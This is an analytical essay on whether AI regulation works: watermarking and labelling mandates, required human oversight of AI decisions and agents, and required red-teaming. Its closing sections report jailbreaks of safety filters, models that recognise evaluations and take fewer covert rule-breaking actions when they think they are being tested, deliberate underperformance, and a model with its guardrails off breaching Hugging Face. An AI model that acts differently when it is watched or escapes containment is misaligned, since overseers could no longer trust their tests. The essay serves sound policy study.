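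Anthropic plans to mark Claude's text with a secret statistical pattern in its word choices. According to the company, people can copy the text and edit it to some extent without destroying the pattern, but detection may fail when a passage is short or factual (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*). Even a high detection score shows only that Claude was involved, because the mark can appear on a person's own writing if they used Claude to edit it (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*). A school that forbids AI-written essays but allows AI proofreading could not tell from the score alone whether a student had broken its rule.

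### Article 50(2) and the European Code

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The marks must be effective and reliable, survive alteration and work across different companies' systems, but only as far as current technology, cost and the type of content allow. A provider that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

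The article names no technique. The detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues completed in June 2026. They concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content, so signatories must put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text, such as a chat message, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough.

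The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), or about 150 words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. If the formula counts tokens instead of words, the example with a score of 6.5 is exactly at this threshold. Editing that halved the excess would reduce the score to 3.3, which about one unmarked text in a thousand would reach by chance.

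That error rate might be acceptable for an investigator who has other evidence, but not for an employer screening thousands of job applications. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore let providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and the police, until more reliable detectors exist. Until then, an ordinary reader may have no way to check for a mark that the law requires.

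The requirements became looser in several places between the first draft and the final version.

| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of output, so that people can look up a copy | Mandatory where other marks fall short | Optional |
| Very short text | No exemption from watermarking | Exempt below 200 tokens |
| Marking built into the model | Mandatory for model developers, including for downloadable weights | Encouraged |
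| Detecting AI content that carries no mark | Mandatory for developers whose models others build on | Optional |
| Helping people find the right detector | A shared detector, or instructions in the file | One of four options, by 2 February 2027 |

In the first draft, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged a weakness in watermarking downloadable models. The watermark's key has to come with the model, at least implicitly, which limits the watermark's security. The final Code also describes methods for detecting unmarked AI content as not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards. In both cases, the drafters proposed requiring an immature method, then withdrew the requirement within six months, before it bound anyone.

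The European Commission's (2026) second draft, published in March, would have required an extra watermark in images, audio and video that anyone could read and that would point to the right detector. In the final version, this "signpost" is one of the four options. The others are a standard way to route queries between detectors, a detector that several companies share, and anything that works comparably well. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) still describes the overall obligation as harder than before, because it now has a deadline.

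The Code has an equivalence clause that lets a firm use another method if it shows that the method works at least as well. This reduces the risk of lock-in, but equivalence is hard to prove. The March draft required independently verified benchmarks, and the final version calls for recognised ones. Until those exist, a firm may rely on its own documented tests, which a regulator can review. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, observed that all providers will at first depend on internal testing. This means new methods can qualify, but it also makes it hard for regulators to tell a good watermark from a poor one.

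Firms that do not sign the Code have to show each national authority that their own measures are adequate, according to the European Commission. Signing is much simpler, so most firms will probably use the methods the Code names. For signed metadata, their choice may be limited to C2PA, an open standard that technology and media companies developed together. The Code never mentions C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says that no other standard meets the Code's criteria. Like any widely shared format, C2PA would be hard to replace.

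### The duties in California, China and India

California's labelling requirement covers images, video and audio but not text. Since 30 September 2026, when the latest of several amendments took effect, it has applied to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state, regardless of how many users it has (Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026)). The hidden label, which already had to include the provider's name and other details, must now also state whether the system created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing and colour changes do not count as alterations. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the label.

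California no longer requires providers to offer users a visible label. This avoids some of the false reassurance that Senator Becker feared such labels would give, but people will learn nothing unless they or their platform checks the file.

China's mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, is the most prescriptive of these regimes. It took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a set of labelling rules, and it requires visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata. The lettering on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, and the hidden label has a fixed set of fields for the company that generated the content and the one that distributed it. The accompanying rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. They also let users obtain a copy without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider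 must then keep a record for at least six months.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that help people create synthetic content must label it prominently and attach permanent metadata or a similar mark, as far as technically feasible. Large social media companies must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of an image. The government dropped that figure after objections, so India, unlike China, does not specify the label's size.

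### Content from people with nothing to hide

In 2025, before these duties applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig audited 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Companies that could mark text had a commercial reason not to. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. According to the report, nearly a third of users OpenAI surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked text and a rival did not.

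A rule that binds every provider removes that fear, and the European duty does seem to have changed what companies do. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of the Code for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In August, Anthropic announced that its future models would watermark text, and attributed the change to the AI Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, reported that the marking would also apply outside Europe. This is good evidence that the mandate gets firms to do more than they would otherwise. But the signatories have only promised to comply, and someone would have to repeat the 2025 audit to find out how many do.

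Some of Anthropic's critics argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it alters the model's choice of words. Bontcheva replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She helped write the rule, so an older trial by Google is better evidence. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google added the SynthID-Text watermark to some of the Gemini chatbot's answers and compared users' ratings across nearly 20 million responses. There was no significant difference between marked and unmarked answers, which supports the claim that watermarks don't harm quality. The trial could not show whether the marks survived in the essays and emails people later made from those answers.

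Labels on pictures and video often fail at the platform where people see them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social media services, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The European Code encourages but does not require signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. The watermark is meant to be the backup, but it helps only if the platform looks for it or a suspicious viewer runs a detector. Fact-checkers have had to upload a suspect image to each AI company's detector in turn, according to IPTC, and few ordinary viewers would do that. The February 2027 deadline should make checking easier.

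When people do see a label, they often misread it. Bontcheva and colleagues state that a label should inform people that content is artificial in origin, and is not meant to indicate whether it is trustworthy. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested how about 5,000 people in the United States and Britain responded to such labels. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Many assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help.

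Better wording may reduce the misunderstanding. Freshfields reported that when the EU's icons were tested in several member states, people noticed and understood versions with an explicit word such as "modified" much better than those without. But noticeable labels can put honest users at a disadvantage. A charity that labels its AI-drawn poster, for example, may lose readers to one that doesn't. According to Uuk, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it.

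Watermarks and provenance labels work fairly well for honest users when a system adds the mark automatically and nobody removes it. The laws focus on the companies that add marks, but most of the remaining failures happen later, when platforms handle the content and readers interpret the labels. India and China already place duties on platforms, and California's 2025 amendments extended its law to large platforms.

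### People who want to deceive

People can remove every kind of mark that these laws require. For watermarks, both theory and practical experience support this. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without greatly reducing the content's quality. They expected these assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improved. The proof does not mean that removal is always quick or easy, and a watermark that takes an hour of skilled work to remove will still stop many pranksters.

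California requires labels to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, but this may be unattainable against skilled attackers. The European Code takes a more practical approach by requiring signatories to test their marks against common changes such as compression, cropping and screenshots, and separately against deliberate attacks. It also bars them from selling or promoting tools for defeating the marks. Neither the law nor the code binds someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer and controls the software that adds the mark.

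Marking AI content can slightly help a deceiver. Suppose a news feed has 1,000 pictures, of which AI made 300, including 10 meant to deceive. Without labels, each picture has a 30% chance of being AI-made and a 1% chance of being an AI-made deception. If the 290 honest AI pictures carry labels and the 10 deceptive ones do not, 710 pictures remain unlabelled. A viewer then has good reason to think an unlabelled picture is not AI-made, since the chance that it is has fallen to 1.4%. But the only unlabelled AI pictures are the deceptive ones, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is an AI-made deception is also 1.4%, up from 1% without labels.

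Experiments suggest that people draw the wrong conclusion in such cases. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines led readers to judge the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. The effect of AI labels could be smaller, because those warnings were about falsehood rather than AI, or larger, because AI labels will be far more common than fact-checkers' warnings.

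People trying to deceive others can also forge marks. Someone who put an AI company's watermark on a genuine photograph of police violence could use the company's detector to discredit the photograph. The Code requires providers to assess this danger, and the March draft stated that its publicly readable watermark "cannot provide security guarantees". Signed metadata is much harder to forge, as long as the signing key stays secret.

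It is unclear who is responsible when someone removes a robust mark from a deepfake and the video then spreads widely, a case described by Slaughter and May (2026). The provider has complied with its duty, the platform did not make the video, and the person who made it may be impossible to find.

Required marks, then, work poorly for catching deceivers. They will catch careless people, which has some value because many frauds are hasty, and an intact mark gives investigators a lead. But the people likely to do the most harm have the strongest reasons to remove the mark or use a system that never adds one, so a legislature that justifies a marking rule as a way to fight fraud and election interference is promising more than the methods can deliver.

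### Proving that a real picture is real

A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video was made with AI. The lack of an AI mark does not disprove this, because a forger would have removed the mark. Article 50(2) applies only to AI output, so even full compliance by providers cannot help the journalist who shot the video prove that it is real.

Signed metadata can help if the camera signs each recording as it is made. An editor can then confirm which device produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The scene could still have been staged, but the signature rebuts the claim that AI generated the video. Proving that a recording is authentic is also the only use of a mark where a deceiver gains little by removing it, because a recording without a signature is unproven.

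Most recordings have no signature, and people may come to distrust them as a result. A witness with an old phone could have the only footage of a crime. Others will avoid signing their recordings for their own safety, because a signature that identifies a device may help to identify its owner. California generally bars its providers' verification tools from revealing personal information without consent, but a hostile government could use other tools.

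California's 2025 amendments also extended its law to manufacturers of cameras and other recording devices. The first draft of the European Code encouraged AI companies to record the origin of fully human work too, but the final version's provenance measure covers only AI content. Of the three purposes, authenticating real recordings has the most reliable technique, and the European marking rule does the least to promote it.

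## Does required human oversight work?

Laws on human oversight put a person between an AI system's output and the people it affects. These laws help only if that person catches the system's mistakes, and research on automation gives reasons to doubt that the person will.

### What Article 14 and SB 947 require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar, which stops only the system in use and not every copy of the model behind it.

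The article also requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. This is a modest aim, since people can know about the tendency and still give in to it.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

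California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier version a year before, signed it on 30 September 2026 over the objections of the business group CalChamber, which called its definitions too broad, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Tobey and colleagues note that no other US state has such a ban.

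Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. This reviewer has real power, because the employer may not use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. But the law doesn't define "primarily" or specify what training the reviewer needs or how long the review should take.

The reviewer may also corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty scanner undercounts a warehouse worker's parcels, a reviewer who compares the worker's score with the scanner's log will find that they agree. An earlier version of the law required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final version does not.

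### Why reviewers can add errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. People miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. Green also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called supervising automation "an impossible task". Organisations usually automate a job because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine.

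Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each will see a wrong one about every ten minutes, among many right ones that look just like it. She corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, which removes 20 errors, but she also overturns 4% of the 950 right ones, which adds 38. The number of errors rises from 50 to 68.

If *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns, her review reduces errors only when:

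c × p > f × (1 − p)

Several changes would reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Errors before review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| She corrects 80% of wrong decisions | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 |
| She overturns only 1% of right decisions | 50 | 20 | about 10 | about 40 |
| The system makes 200 errors | 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
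| She reviews only 100 flagged decisions, 30 of them wrong | 50 | 12 | about 3 | about 41 |

Flagging cuts her work by nine-tenths, but it depends on the system identifying which of its decisions are doubtful. The formula also shows why review becomes harder to justify as systems improve. If the system made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer would correct four, so she would reduce the number of errors only if she overturned fewer than four of the 990 right decisions.

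Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If the 1,000 decisions were dismissals under SB 947, her review would save 20 workers from wrongful dismissal and let 38 keep jobs they should have lost. A legislature could reasonably accept that result if it thought wrongly dismissing a worker was at least twice as bad as wrongly keeping one.

The two-person check relies on a similar judgment. Suppose two people with her record independently check 1,000 face matches, 50 of them wrong, and either can reject a match. They would let through only 18 of the wrong matches, but would also reject about 74 correct ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong match can lead to an arrest. The benefit shrinks if the second person usually defers to the first, and it disappears where a government uses the policing exemption.

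### What experiments have found

Green examined 41 laws, policies and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions that machines make alone, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He found that most research contradicts the documents' assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were.

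People also override good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release. Green treats these decisions as harmful, though some judges may have known things that the algorithm did not. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on how people and AI perform together, published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much like the oversight described in Article 14. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was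 better.

The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 higher than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

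Whether an oversight law improves decisions depends on what firms would do without it. If a firm would otherwise let software decide alone, a required reviewer helps only by improving on the software's decisions, and in the hotel example the reviewer would have lowered accuracy by four percentage points. If the firm would otherwise have used people alone, the same combination of person and software is a large improvement, but that improvement comes from the AI, not the oversight duty.

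Newer AI has not changed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to gather results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this correlation may have other causes. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

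Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as promote accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one applicant from each pair, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task.

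About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on its system might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals followed its advice as readily as those with the fair system did. Professionals without AI favoured women, while those with the generic system favoured men. The fair system removed the gender bias but did not reduce the nationality bias.

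Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore blame algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, more than automation bias. An interface that warns people against overreliance could increase that reluctance. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The payments were only a few euros, so people might take more care over real applicants, but they would also face more pressure from their employers.

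### People supervising AI agents

Overseeing an agent differs from reviewing a single recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to judge an agent's actions while it works, because some mistakes are irreversible and checking the final output will not reliably reveal them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

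Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round scores. Across both rounds they fixed 39%, close to the rate of the reviewer in the worked example. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

People who found a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 pieces of work would take 180 hours. Confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had found the defect, since people who missed one rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

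Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they are worrying because four of the six tasks in this study contained faulty code, whereas a reliable agent would give its supervisor far longer runs of correct work.

A law can weaken oversight if it leads firms to ask for approval too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agent incidents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effects. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.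 Incident reports leave out the times when a prompt prevented damage, so they cannot show that prompts are useless. But a firm could present a log of approvals as proof of oversight even if nobody had read the requests.

Better interfaces can speed up human oversight without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display that shows what a web-browsing agent has done. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they became more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A regulator that judged the new interface by speed or users' confidence would have approved it.

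People may contribute more when they check something the machine cannot. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents caught 12% to 26% of the errors that the lower-level agents made. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. This fits the finding that dividing the work improves results.

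Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as largely artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. Workplace reviewers may have more experience and more at stake than laboratory volunteers, but they also work longer shifts.

### Accountability, contestability and dignity

Defenders of human oversight can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. A dismissed worker may want to know who made the decision and to explain their side to someone who can change it. Green acknowledges that weighing individual circumstances requires human judgment, and cites studies in which people found evaluation by algorithms dehumanising. Human review may still be worthwhile if it slightly raises the error rate but lets people challenge the process.

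SB 947 serves this purpose better than it serves accuracy. The employer must tell the worker that it relied primarily on an automated system and name a human contact. The worker can also ask for a description of their data that the system used, and may spot a mistake the reviewer missed. In court, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that oversight policies encourage this by making front-line staff responsible for a system their superiors chose. California's AB 2575, which awaited the governor's decision in mid-September 2026, would prevent developers and users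 of clinical AI from defending a lawsuit by citing a health worker's decision to follow or override the AI.

Article 14's defenders can add that it leaves the design of oversight open, so providers could adopt a better method without a change in the law. For example, a provider could ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, which Green considers promising, or send them only doubtful cases. But this freedom also makes compliance hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective.

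### When the duty has evidence behind it

The evidence supports requiring human review where the reviewer is better than the system at the part of the decision they check, or has relevant information that the system lacks. Reviewers also need time to examine the evidence behind an output, and the authority to reject it without risking their jobs. The system's errors must be common enough, or its warnings good enough, for reviewers to correct more mistakes than they introduce. But a very high error rate does not justify requiring review, and Green recommends that a system like Detroit's no longer be used.

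A doctor who examines a patient before seeing the AI's diagnosis may meet these conditions, but a clerk who approves hundreds of accurate credit decisions an hour almost certainly does not. Requiring that clerk's approval would probably add errors. Review on appeal might suit such cases better, because the people affected often know which decisions are wrong. But as Green warns, many of them lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and the harm may happen before anyone hears their case.

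Regulators could find out which situation they face by testing the reviewers. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to make such tests mandatory. A firm could mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's normal work, then measure how many wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and how many right ones they overturn. The second figure is needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Such tests would turn Article 14's requirement for effective oversight into something close to a performance standard, without prescribing a particular interface.

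## Does required red-teaming work?

Red-teaming can reveal a model's faults, but it makes the public safer only if someone acts on the findings. A law requiring it can therefore fail because testers miss a fault, or because a developer finds one and releases the model anyway.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the European Code

The red-teaming duty began as a reporting rule. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, required the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their red-team results. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on testing, developers had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run no such tests had no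 results to report. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and an official expected that no system then on the market would meet that threshold, according to CIO Dive. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't say which protocols. The Act's *Recital 114* stresses testing before release and lets providers use their own staff or independent outsiders "as appropriate".

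Most of the detail is in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The chapter's testing appendix, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, answers several questions that the order and the Act leave open.

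| Question | Executive Order 14110 | AI Act | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Not specified | The provider or outsiders | A qualified internal team and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |
| For how long? | Not specified | Not specified | Long enough to do it competently; at least 20 business days suits most risks |
| With what access? | Not specified | Not specified | "Adequate" access, including, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards |
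| What follows from a failure? | The company describes its safety measures | The provider must reduce systemic risks | The provider may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |

Even the Code leaves developers a lot of discretion. A company doesn't have to use outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already accepted as safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, and that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice.

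The developer also writes the criteria for an acceptable risk. These must normally include measurable levels of danger and a safety margin, which has to allow for tests that missed some of what a model can do. But a developer could find a serious fault, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model, as long as it justified the decision to the EU's AI Office.

### What a clean test can prove

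Red-teaming can prove that a model is able to produce harmful output, but failed attempts don't establish the limits of what it can do. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), but it might have solved more with better tools or more attempts.

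If testers find no failures at all, statistics can still limit how often the model fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses. A model with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure in a million.

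A red-team test that finds no failures is good evidence against common faults but poor evidence against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much such a result should change our estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose a model fails on either 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200, and both rates seem equally likely. If it passes 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, the probability that the higher rate is the true one falls from 50% to about 7%. If the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to 44%. Kaur compared eight test suites against this standard and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

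### Why red-teaming breaks the rule's assumptions

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but red-teamers usually find a promising trick and try many versions of it. If 10,000 prompts consist of 200 ideas, each reworded 50 times, and the rewordings of each idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 200 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.03%.

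The trials also have to represent real use. Red-teamers choose unusual prompts, so a 5% success rate for their attacks doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. If weak attackers fail, that gives little reassurance that strong ones will too. Real failures can multiply suddenly, because one person can publish a working trick that thousands of others copy.

Skilled red-teaming can still provide stronger evidence than a large set of random prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would find a harmful output in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds none, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to learn as much about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if the campaign would also succeed against 90% of safe models, finding none would be no evidence that the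 model is safe. Kaur made up these percentages, so a regulator would need to know the real ones for the team whose report it was reading.

### What testers find and miss

The early record is mixed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and the first two versions of Claude. Every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, while crowdsourced testers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers with little time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Specific examples were published from only half of the exercises, and outsiders often could not tell whether developers had fixed the problems.

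Those models are now old, and later evidence shows how much results depend on who tests and how. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a trial of filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. Over an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 people looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the filters on every forbidden question, and none succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a revised version, and someone found a universal jailbreak within a week. The two groups did not face identical systems, because the revised filters blocked fewer harmless requests. Still, a regulator that saw only the first result could easily have overestimated the method.

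Instructions alone can change what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions that five organisations had written for human testers, varying the harms they named and the level of detail. They gave the 45 resulting versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Very broad and very specific instructions led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm explicitly led to fewer. The experiment did not compare human teams, but it suggests that two competent teams could get different results if their instructions were worded differently. A law that required explicit definitions of harm, as lawyers might prefer, could lead testers to find fewer faults.

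Red-teaming results also depend on chance. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same vulnerable system. Claude gained full control in 61% of its attempts, although some of its other attempts ended early because Anthropic's service was overloaded. Someone who ran the attack only once could have concluded that the system was secure. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target.

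Regulators can't simply compare success rates either, because testers define success differently. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, so one team could report 2% and another 64% for the same weakness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft, examines when such comparisons are valid and, according to Kaur, concludes that they rarely are.

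The share of faults that developers catch before release is harder to estimate. Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 products, but *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current methods work. To measure that share, a developer would have to publish both the faults its testers found and those users found later, and even this would leave out faults nobody had noticed.

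### Models that recognise a test

A test may also mislead because the model behaves differently while being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that it can. OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning.

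More tests may not solve this problem. If a model decides to behave well whenever it detects a test, 10,000 clean trials all result from that one decision. Kaur points out that the combined evidence can't exceed what the decision reveals. The Code tells developers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, but it does not specify how to confirm that they have succeeded.

### When testing causes harm

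Testers sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, which makes an escape more dangerous. OpenAI had switched off the model's guardrails for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) noted that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. A law that requires thorough testing of dangerous abilities therefore needs to require containment too. The Code asks signatories to protect models during testing and to run them in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.

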